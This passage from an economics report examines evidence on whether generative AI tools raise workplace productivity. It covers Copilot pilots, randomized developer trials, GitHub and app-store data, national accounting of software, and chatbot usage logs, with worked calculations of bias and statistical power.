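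### One department's diaries

The Department for Business and Trade held 1,000 of the licences and did its own evaluation (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). About 70% of its licences went to volunteers and 30% to a random sample of staff. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it (Department for Business and Trade, 2025, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*). It received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, which covered 1,424 tasks.

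The department then made two corrections that the cross-government survey lacked. It counted the time spent on a task as lost if the user discarded Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available. For example, an analyst who spends half an hour on a summary that would have taken her two hours by hand has saved an hour and a half. But if she never uses the summary, or wouldn't have written one without Copilot, she has lost half an hour.

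| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, after both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The second correction is probably too harsh, because a summary that an analyst would never have written by hand may still be worth the half hour.

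Multiplying the corrected average for each kind of task by the number of times people recorded it gives about 610 hours saved in the week, or two hours for each of the 300 diarists. That is 24 minutes per working day, almost exactly what the cross-government survey found. Without the corrections, the figure would be about 56 minutes. The match is partly luck, since the survey made no such corrections, but the department clearly did not find that Copilot saved its users less time than other civil servants reported.

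The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings from Copilot were leading to higher productivity. Some users said they spent the time on policy work, others on training sessions or a lunchtime walk. Colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had them, but only six such colleagues were interviewed. The department says that productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected little data on it. It also had no data on participants from before the pilot. The evaluation therefore doesn't show that Copilot had no effect.

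Microsoft's usage records are a better reason to doubt the larger savings. They show an average of 72 Copilot actions per licence holder over the pilot's 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, a person would have to save an average of 23 minutes per action, counting even one-line queries about an email. The people who kept diaries probably used Copilot more than that, but the average licence holder is very unlikely to have saved 26 minutes a day.

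### Email at 66 companies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Copilot for six months. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, used activity records from Microsoft's own programs instead of asking workers how much time they had saved. The records show when people open emails, join meetings and edit documents, but not the content.

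Workers had spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Those who received a licence spent 1.3 hours less than the comparison group, or about 15 minutes per working day. Many of them rarely used Copilot, so Dillon and colleagues also estimate the effect on regular users, meaning people who used it in at least half of the weeks:

effect on regular users = effect of a licence ÷ increase in the share of regular users

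The estimated saving for regular users is 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of email time. The two estimates imply that licences raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.29 ÷ 3.56 = 0.36). The 3.6-hour estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time, because it attributes the whole saving to regular users.

The workers replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they did roughly the same email work in less time. This is strong evidence that some reported time savings are real. Almost a quarter of the time saved, 0.3 hours a week, was outside normal working hours. Savings there can raise official productivity even if output stays the same.

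It is harder to say what happened to the rest of the time. Time spent in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot most in Teams, Microsoft's meeting program. What the researchers call concentration time rose by almost four hours a week per regular user. But this only means blocks of at least half an hour in the working day without email, so it rises almost automatically when people spend less time on email, whatever they do instead.

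The closest thing to a measure of output is the number of documents that a worker completed as the main editor. It rose by 0.03 a week from an average of 0.76, a 4% increase that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2% to 10%. Even with about 2,500 workers who used Word enough to be included, the results are consistent with either a 5% gain in documents or no gain.

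Dillon and colleagues think that people changed the parts of their work they could change alone. A worker can change how she handles email by herself, but shortening meetings requires her colleagues to agree, and the typical participant had only one close coworker with a licence. The workers may also have had no use for more documents.

### How a pilot can miss a real gain

The British trial lasted three months, but many people had less time with Copilot because some departments didn't finish handing out licences until the end of October. The Christmas holidays also disrupted December. Somebody who got Copilot in late October had perhaps seven normal working weeks to learn which tasks it was useful for, and managers were unlikely to reorganise their teams around a tool they would lose access to on 31 December.

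Many licences also go unused. In the average week, 36% of licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade didn't open Copilot. In the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, workers with licences used it in 41% of weeks, with company averages between 6% and 75%. An average over all licence holders includes those who didn't use Copilot, so a saving of 3.6 hours among regular users can become 1.3 hours overall.

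The amount of incoming work may also limit a team's output. Suppose ten officials answer all 500 letters that arrive each week. If Copilot makes each reply 5% faster, the same ten officials still answer 500 letters. The pilot could reveal the gain only if the team had a backlog, a higher target or fewer staff.

A trial can miss a real gain in output if the comparison group also uses AI. By the time of these trials, anyone could open ChatGPT in a browser. Dillon and colleagues note that workers in both groups of their experiment may have used other AI tools, and that some in the comparison group obtained Copilot licences.

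Suppose AI raises a user's output by 5%. In the pilot group 70% of people use it. In the comparison group 40% use chatbots on their own accounts, which are just as good. The pilot group then produces 3.5% more than it would without AI, and the comparison group 2% more:

measured difference = (0.70 − 0.40) × 5% = 1.5%

A difference of 1.5% is also very hard to detect, because people's output varies for many other reasons. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

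n ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of output between people, a measure of how widely it varies, and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If output varies by 20% between people, the pilot needs 16 × 0.20² ÷ 0.015², or about 2,800 people in each group. The number depends heavily on how many people in the comparison group use AI.

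| Comparison group using AI | Measured difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | about 520 |
| 20% | 2.5% | about 1,020 |
| 40% | 1.5% | about 2,800 |
| 60% | 0.5% | about 25,600 |

With 50 people in each group, the 100-person consultancy could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 11%, by the same formula. If it found no difference, it would have learned almost nothing about whether AI works.

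Measuring each person's output before the pilot, as a baseline, would greatly reduce the number of people needed. If output before and during the pilot has a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the baseline removes 64% of the variance and cuts the number from 2,800 to about 1,000. The Department for Business and Trade had no baseline. The cross-government trial was more than large enough. If the organisers had withheld 10,000 of the 20,000 licences at random for three months, they could have detected a 0.8% difference in output. They would still have needed an output to count, which exists for case workers but barely exists for people who advise ministers.

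A company that knows how many people in each group use AI can correct the result, much as Dillon and colleagues did for regular use. Dividing 1.5% by the 30-point difference in use gives the full 5%. But employees in the comparison group may not disclose their use. A manager who believes that nobody in that group uses AI would divide by 70% and conclude that AI raises a user's output by 2.1%, less than half the true effect.

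Still, 1.5% is the right figure for a manager deciding whether to pay for licences, who needs to compare their cost with what they add to the chatbots people already use. It should not be read as the value of AI to the company.

### How a survey can invent a gain

Self-reported savings can also be too high. People who write a report with Copilot don't write the same report without it, so they have to guess how long that would have taken. Most civil servants in the trial liked Copilot and knew they would lose it when the trial ended, which gave them some reason to describe it generously.

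Because the form has no option for lost time, errors in people's guesses can produce an average saving where there is none. Suppose Copilot saves nobody any time, but half of users guess 20 minutes a day too high and half guess 20 minutes too low. The first half report a saving of 20 minutes. The second half believe Copilot slowed them down by 20 minutes, but they choose "none or less than 5 minutes" because it is the lowest option. The average reported saving is then more than ten minutes a day, although the true saving is zero. If most people really do save time, few would want to give a negative answer, so the distortion is smaller.

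The Department for Business and Trade checked its diaries by watching 11 people work. Six had Copilot and five didn't, and each did one of two sets of exercises. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Quality with Copilot | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
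| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Copilot users summarised reports better and in under a third of the time. Their Excel work was slower and worse, although the diary estimates, even after the corrections, showed Copilot saving 0.6 hours on data analysis. Copilot users made PowerPoint slides nearly eight minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for slides made by hand. That time saving also overstates the gain if someone has to spend part of it fixing the slides.

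The Department for Business and Trade concludes that the observed tasks show similar trends to the diaries and that bias therefore had little effect. This overstates the agreement, since the department also reports that the results conflict with the diaries for two of the four tasks. With only two or three people per cell, one slow typist could change any of these figures, so the observed tasks can't confirm or refute the diaries.

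### Nine executives in ten

Executives see the whole company's accounts, so they might notice a gain that a three-month pilot misses. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives at companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. Respondents could choose no effect, an increase of less than 5% or more than 5%, or a decrease of less than 5% or more than 5%.

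On average, 89% chose no effect. Counting a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, the researchers estimated an average gain of 0.29% over three years. The February 2026 abstract by Yotzov and colleagues gave the share that saw no effect as "over 80%", and the March revision raised this to about nine in ten.

| Country | No effect on productivity so far | Expected effect over next three years |
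|---|---|---|
| United States | 91% | +2.3% |
| Britain | 89% | +1.9% |
| Germany | 91% | +0.9% |
| Australia | 79% | +0.9% |
| All | 89% | +1.4% |

An executive would probably notice if AI had raised sales per employee by 10%, so these answers are good evidence against large gains, but they are poor evidence against small ones. If the consultancy turned all of its 77 saved hours into extra reports, its sales per employee would rise by about 1.9%. Losing one client could easily reduce sales by more than that, and a manager who didn't know about the chatbots would sincerely answer "no effect".

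The survey therefore can't distinguish an attribution gap from a gain that never reached sales. Its definition of AI also includes robots, so the 0.29% is not an estimate for generative AI alone.

Executives expect AI to have much larger effects over the next three years, though 60% still foresee no effect on productivity. They expect AI to reduce employment at their own companies by 0.7%, which Yotzov and colleagues translate into about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. British companies expect to make about two thirds of their cuts by hiring fewer people. The forecast excludes new companies, which may create jobs with AI.

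The executives' forecasts of sales and employment a year ahead have been fairly reliable in the past, which is some reason to take their forecasts about AI seriously. But they have little experience with AI compared with their years of experience with sales. British executives raised their productivity forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% in less than a year.

In December 2025 the researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees, who were more positive about what AI had already done for their employer's productivity. They were less optimistic than American executives about future productivity and much more optimistic about jobs. Adding each group's two forecasts gives roughly the growth in output that it expects:

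| American forecasts for the next three years | Productivity | Employment | Implied output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | +2.3% | −1.2% | +1.1% |
| Employees | +0.9% | +0.5% | +1.4% |

The two groups expect similar growth in output but disagree about how many workers it will require. Executives expect about half of their productivity gain to come from having fewer employees. Workers who hide the time they save because they fear losing their jobs may have better reason to do so than most of their colleagues believe.

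### Judging returns in late 2026

More executives now credit AI with gains, but many still can't say how large those gains are. In an October 2026 survey of 100 British chief executives by the accounting firm EY, half put AI in the top three when ranking what had made their companies more productive in the previous twelve months. Just 14% had a complete and current picture of what the tools cost, and 32% saw significant gaps in their ability to judge the return (Shrini, 2026, *Half of UK CEOs rank AI as a top productivity driver*).

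The ranking is consistent with the finding, less than a year earlier, that 89% of British executives had seen no effect. A ranking doesn't show the size of each gain, so in a year when little else improved, AI could come third with a gain of 0.3%. The 100 chief executives may also run quite different companies from those in the central bank's panel.

Similarly, more than eight in ten executives in a survey for Google Cloud saw value in AI, but about a quarter saw a return on their investment, according to Gibson (2026), in *Execs see AI value, but ROI is still elusive*. Google sells AI to companies and would presumably have liked to report that more executives saw a return. In November, Hale (2026), in *'The progress is real'*, reported that some firms in a study by the consultancy Deloitte were finally seeing returns but still lacked insight into what worked.

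The share with a return, a quarter, is far higher than the 5% in the 2025 report on failed AI projects. The two surveys covered different people and measured different things, so comparing them is a poor way to judge how much companies have improved.

Companies can see some benefits of AI more easily than others. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. A company can easily price a subscription it didn't buy, as it can a cancelled outsourcing contract. The survey also describes organisations as still trying to capture more of the benefits that workers get from using AI individually.

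PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (August 2026) reports that large companies are raising their spending on AI even though they expect to take five or six years to earn it back. A three-month trial covers about a twentieth of that time.

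## Programmers, whose AI use leaves records

Software developers leave a record at almost every step of their work. On GitHub, the main platform for storing and sharing code, every saved batch of changes, called a commit, has an author and a date. Developers propose finished changes in pull requests, which colleagues can check before merging them into the shared code. They publish finished versions as releases, and app stores count the downloads. Researchers can therefore follow a gain from the first line of code to the customer, which is much harder to do with a market report or a legal opinion.

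Programmers' AI use is often recorded as well. Employers have logs of who used which coding assistant and when, and some assistants open pull requests under their own names. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of more than 30 million GitHub contributions, which found that by the end of 2024, developers in the United States were writing about a third of new functions (small units of a program) with AI's help. If large gains from AI go unnoticed elsewhere only because nobody records who uses it, similar gains should be visible in software.

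### Nineteen percent slower

The first widely quoted estimate of how much AI speeds up programming came from GitHub's own researchers. They had 95 developers build a simple web server, and those with GitHub's Copilot assistant finished 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, notes that every later attempt to extend this result to a broader population has found a smaller gain.

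METR (2026), an AI research organisation, ran the best-known later trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and broke them into pieces of an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

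The developers thought AI had sped them up. METR (2026), reporting on a later survey, puts their average error at 40 percentage points, which implies they estimated a speedup of roughly 20%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, they were wrong by more than 20 points, so the gap between felt and measured speed is better established than the slowdown.

The gap may exist partly because AI does the first part of a task very quickly. Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 415 software practitioners for *The Fast and Spurious*. One said that AI gets 70% of the way in a few minutes, but the last 30% can take almost as long as the whole job used to, because somebody has to review the code thoroughly.

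The 40-point gap between felt and actual speed comes from only 16 people using the tools of early 2025, though, and METR knows of no other study that measured both on the same people in the same way, so it can't be used as a general correction. AI users elsewhere say they save about 5.5% of their hours. If they were wrong by as much, they would be losing a third of their working time by using AI.

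### Two hours or twenty

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which edit and test code on their own. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved.

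The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Withholding even a few such tasks from a trial can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take five hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total by 28%, from 65 hours to 47. If she withholds the tenth task, the trial finds no effect.

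Unfinished tasks cause a similar bias. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. If people abandon the hardest of these tasks, they finish only the quicker ones, and working without AI looks faster than it is. Agents also make it hard to time a task, because a developer can work on something else while the agent runs.

METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also made developers choosier, so their reluctance doesn't only reflect how useful AI is. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much more. It was becoming difficult for METR to find a comparison group at all, whereas the risk in the office trials of Copilot was that people in the comparison group would quietly use AI.

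METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent felt three times as fast with AI but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was asked. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would have taken her weeks by hand, even though her project hardly needed one.

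Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and other respondents came from its staff's professional networks.

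### The company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of asking people to give up AI by using the records of a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its staff had little reason to use private accounts. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

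Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the researchers used logs that show when each developer first used an AI tool. They applied the Danish study's difference-in-differences method, but with a separate starting date for each developer. The comparison group was colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed, including 113 who never used the tools. By this estimate, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached 1.46 times its earlier level as use accumulated.

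The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and occurred among both users and non-users. Better AI models, automated code review or something unrelated to AI could have caused it. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

The lower figure is also uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, estimate average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this difference may exist because productive people use the tools more.

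Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers don't seem to have split changes to meet a target for pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But AI tools tend to write longer code than people do, so the extra lines are weak evidence of extra substance. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew by 2.6 times, against 2.1 for those that added features. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

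Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Total pull requests grew by more, so the share that were reverts fell slightly.

A study at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, points to a gain of similar size. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared 16,223 of the company's engineers with themselves over 43 weeks. Engineers completed roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in other weeks when they spent the same amount of time coding.

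### Fewer people read the code

At the company that doubled its pull requests, the total number, which also reflects a growing staff, rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people who reviewed them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. He and colleagues describe how the company coped:

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
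| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company kept up mostly by having software check the code. AI-written changes that people still reviewed took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge than the same developer's other changes of similar size.

The steady revert rate offers limited reassurance about code quality, because developers revert a change when somebody notices that it causes trouble, and fewer people were reading the code. The revert rate also doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain in three years. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

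Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request increased more than tenfold, not counting the cost of people's time.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which complete whole tasks on their own.

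The researchers matched each person who adopted an AI tool with somebody who had been about as active exactly one year earlier. They didn't compare people within the same year because apparent non-users might have been using AI without leaving a trace in public code. This method deals with the hidden use that can distort an office pilot, but it also counts anything else that changed between the two years as an effect of AI. As a check, they applied the same method to two products without AI. One had no lasting effect and the other raised commits by 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents.

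The table gives the increase at each stage about half a year after adoption. The researchers calculated the middle column from their model.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | starting point | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 50% |
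| Releases | 10% | 9% | 30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates for the three generations, so no single group of developers started without AI and then increased its output by 180%. The percentages are also averages of individual changes. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. The least active developers had the largest percentage increases, so total output grew by less than the percentages in the table.

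The 30% figure for releases may instead be too low. A percentage change from zero is undefined, so Demirer and colleagues had to exclude everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. For Claude Code, that left 2,800 of about 17,300 adopters in the estimate. It therefore misses any developer who published her first program thanks to AI. Releases can also get bigger, but a count treats a version with ten new features the same as one with two.

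### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model of weak links, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work such as checking and design. If output at one stage grows by a factor *G* and human work stays the same, the next stage grows by

next *G* = [θ*G*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier output and σ measures how easily it can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete raised lines of code by a factor of 3.28, so the files should grow by

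(0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54

or 54%. Four more rounds of the same calculation give 9% more releases.

With an unlimited supply of code, the term with *G* disappears in the first round, and releases still rise by only about 9.5% after all five rounds. In this model, slightly more than tripling the code already brings nearly all the possible benefit of writing code faster. Agents do better because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

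The model assumes that human work causes the shrinkage. Its good fit doesn't prove this, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can match many series of five shrinking numbers.

The reviewers' doubled workload at the company with the target suggests that human review is a bottleneck. But Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset receive no review, so a review queue can't be what delays them. In many public projects, the limit is more likely to be deciding what to build, testing it and making the parts work together.

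Researchers also disagree about how much extra reviewing AI code needs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found longer waits but no increase in rounds.

Some of the additional code probably isn't worth much. Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores, where software reaches users. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new apps for Google's Android also rose, after years of decline. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, judged by ratings at Apple and downloads at Google, didn't rise. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

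The researchers conclude that the new apps have brought consumers no noticeable benefit, not even a better choice of niche products. That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that find an audience still grows by a third. People also have limited time for apps, so someone who switches to a better one may benefit without spending more time on apps overall.

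Delay is another possible reason. The effect of interactive agents on releases grew gradually over 30 weeks, which is consistent with finished code taking months to reach users. Three months is also a short time for a new app to become known, especially when twice as many are competing for attention. If delay is the reason, releases and downloads will catch up, and data from 2027 should show whether they do.

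### Programs for one user

Release counts miss software that companies write for internal use, such as payroll or warehouse programs, and changes to websites, which can happen every day without a formal release. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't cover internal software. They also exclude tools such as Replit and Lovable, which let people who aren't programmers build an app by describing what they want.

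Even among people who use developers' tools, most activity may go undetected. The researchers checked their method against GitHub's internal data for November 2025 and found that public projects revealed only 24% of the people who used autonomous agents.

There seems to be no direct count of the programs people now write for their own use, but indirect evidence suggests growth. Since early 2025, the number of new public projects on GitHub has increased faster than the earlier trend would predict. At the company with the target, adopting AI raised managers' output of pull requests by 86%, the largest increase of any group, and He and colleagues think AI is letting managers who had written little code contribute more. The McKinsey survey also suggests growth, since some organisations in it built software instead of buying it.

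None of this measures how useful the programs are. Suppose an analyst at the 100-person consultancy, who can't program, spends two working days getting a chatbot to write a script that collects the figures for her weekly report. The script saves her an hour a week, so she recovers the time after 16 weeks. If it stops working after ten weeks because a website changed its layout, she has lost six hours. If it runs for two years, she gains more than two working weeks. GitHub would have no record of either outcome.

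### Cheaper software, smaller investment

National statisticians do try to count the software that a company's programmers write for its own use. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of business software: prepackaged software, which is sold off the shelf; custom software, which another firm makes to order; and own-account software, which a business develops for itself.

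Own-account software, which an organization writes for its own use, counts as investment and so as part of GDP. Because it has no sale price, statisticians value it at what it cost to make, which is mostly the programmers' pay. They value government services in a similar way, and in both cases the estimate can miss an increase in what people produce for the same pay.

Suppose the consultancy also has a programmer who costs $50 an hour and needs 400 hours to write a scheduling system. The accounts record an investment of $20,000. With AI she needs 200 hours, and the AI tools cost $500, so the recorded investment is $10,500. The consultancy gets the same system either way, but measured investment is $9,500 lower. After subtracting the $500 of purchased AI services, her measured output is $10,000 for 200 hours, or $50 an hour, the same as before AI, although she now works twice as fast.

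If she uses the other 200 hours to write a second system, the two together cost $21,000. Whether this counts as growth depends on the price index. An index for finished software of a given quality would fall by nearly half, and real investment would double. An index based on programmers' wages wouldn't fall at all, so the two systems would count as barely more than one.

The same thing can happen when a company builds software it used to buy. A software licence that lasts several years also counts as investment. If the consultancy replaces a $10,000 licence with a program that takes $2,000 of its programmer's time, recorded investment falls by $8,000. The analyst's script probably isn't counted at all, because estimates of the software that companies write for their own use start from the pay of people in computing jobs.

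The BLS says it captures AI use implicitly, by measuring the software that businesses use in production. Maharaj and colleagues suggest that rapid growth in software investment between 2021 and 2024 may be one sign of rising AI use. But the jump they highlight, in the industry that includes software publishers, came in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year.

Spending on software will become a worse guide to AI use as AI makes software cheaper to write. A company could own twice as many useful programs while its recorded investment stays flat. If those programs later help it sell more, the extra output would appear as unexplained growth because recorded software capital would not have risen to match.

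## Estimating productivity from chatbot usage logs

Lawyers, analysts and managers leave fewer traces of their work than programmers do, but everyone who uses a chatbot leaves a record with the company that runs it. Unlike surveys, these usage logs don't depend on workers' memory or willingness to admit using AI. They could replace surveys if they covered all the chatbots people use at work and researchers could tell from a chat how much time it saved.

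### Seventeen million messages

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies the logs of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that organisations buy and manage centrally. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew roughly fourfold among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025, so about half of the growth came from existing customers.

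To see who was using the chatbot, the researchers analysed 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations for which they had job titles, all sent in the sixth month after each organisation signed up. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users, executives and partners 9%, and finance and marketing staff 5% each. Early-career workers were 7% of users, but each sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same organisation.

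An automated classifier sorted the messages from 973 of these organisations into 60 kinds of task. More than half of users wrote documentation or technical text at least once during the week, and nearly half did technical digital work. Many others drafted messages, looked up facts, or worked on legal, tax or planning questions.

No survey of businesses offers this much detail. However, OpenAI knows who has an account but not how many people each customer employs in each role. If marketing staff are 5% of users, they could be unusually keen on AI if they make up 2% of the workforce, or unusually reluctant if they make up 10%.

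The sevenfold growth is also hard to interpret. ChatGPT may have given longer answers, and some employees may have sent pointless requests to meet a target, as some did at Amazon. Growth accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers, which suggests that something affecting both groups, such as a better model, was partly responsible.

### Non-adopters with users

Chatterji and colleagues note that their data exclude personal accounts, OpenAI's other plans, tools that companies build themselves, and every other provider's products. The omission is large, since about half of Americans who use AI for work do so only through personal accounts. It also means that when a company buys ChatGPT Enterprise and its staff stop using their own accounts, use recorded in the enterprise logs jumps even if nobody works any differently.

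The exclusions matter most when the researchers compare American public companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise with those that didn't. The adopters were larger, with a median of 2,934 employees compared with 424, and the heaviest users among them had higher revenue per employee. Companies that already had high revenue per employee were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, so the comparison doesn't establish that it made companies more productive, and the researchers don't claim that it did.

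A "non-adopter" in this comparison is a company that the researchers couldn't match to an enterprise account. They removed known customers of OpenAI's other business products, but a non-adopter may still have bought Claude or Copilot for all its employees, or have hundreds who use ChatGPT on their phones. If such use is also more common at large, productive companies, the true gap between companies that use AI and those that don't is wider than the measured one.

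An earlier OpenAI study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers classified a sample of conversations with an automated system. Gizmodo reports that work accounted for about 47% of use in June 2024 and 27% a year later.

The share of ChatGPT messages that were for work fell from 47% to 27%, but the number of work messages would still have risen if total messages grew by more than 74% (0.47 ÷ 0.27 = 1.74). United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the daily total, and 27% of 2.5 billion is about 675 million work messages a day. Writing was the most common kind of work, at 40% of work messages, and two thirds of writing requests were to edit, translate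 or otherwise change the user's own text. Somebody who has ChatGPT polish an email saves a few minutes, which is too little to show up in a company's accounts.

The two studies can't simply be added together because nothing links a person's work and private accounts. OpenAI's enterprise logs identify the employer but exclude private accounts. Those are covered in its consumer study, which doesn't identify employers. An analyst who uses her company's ChatGPT for reports and her own account for awkward emails would count as two unrelated people.

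### From conversations to national growth

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) goes further and uses the company's logs to estimate a figure for the whole economy. It starts with 100,000 conversations from free and paid personal accounts. For each one, Claude estimates how long the task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average, and Claude cut that by about 80%.

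Anthropic then matches the conversations to O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks belonging to each occupation. Claude also estimates how workers in an occupation divide their time among those tasks. Programmers, for example, supposedly spend 23% of theirs writing and maintaining code. Each occupation counts in proportion to its share of all American wages. The formula is

annual gain = (1 ÷ 10) × Σ [ *w* × *f* × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI) ]

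where *w* is the occupation's share of total wages, *f* is the share of its time that goes to the task, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up all tasks in all occupations. Tasks that don't appear in the sample count as zero. Anthropic divides by ten because it assumes that everyone will adopt AI for these tasks over ten years.

Suppose an economy has only two tasks. Writing accounts for 20% of labour costs and meetings for the other 80%. A memo takes 60 minutes without AI and 12 with it, while meetings take as long as ever. The total is

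0.20 × ln(60 ÷ 12) + 0.80 × ln(1) = 0.20 × 1.61 + 0 = 0.32

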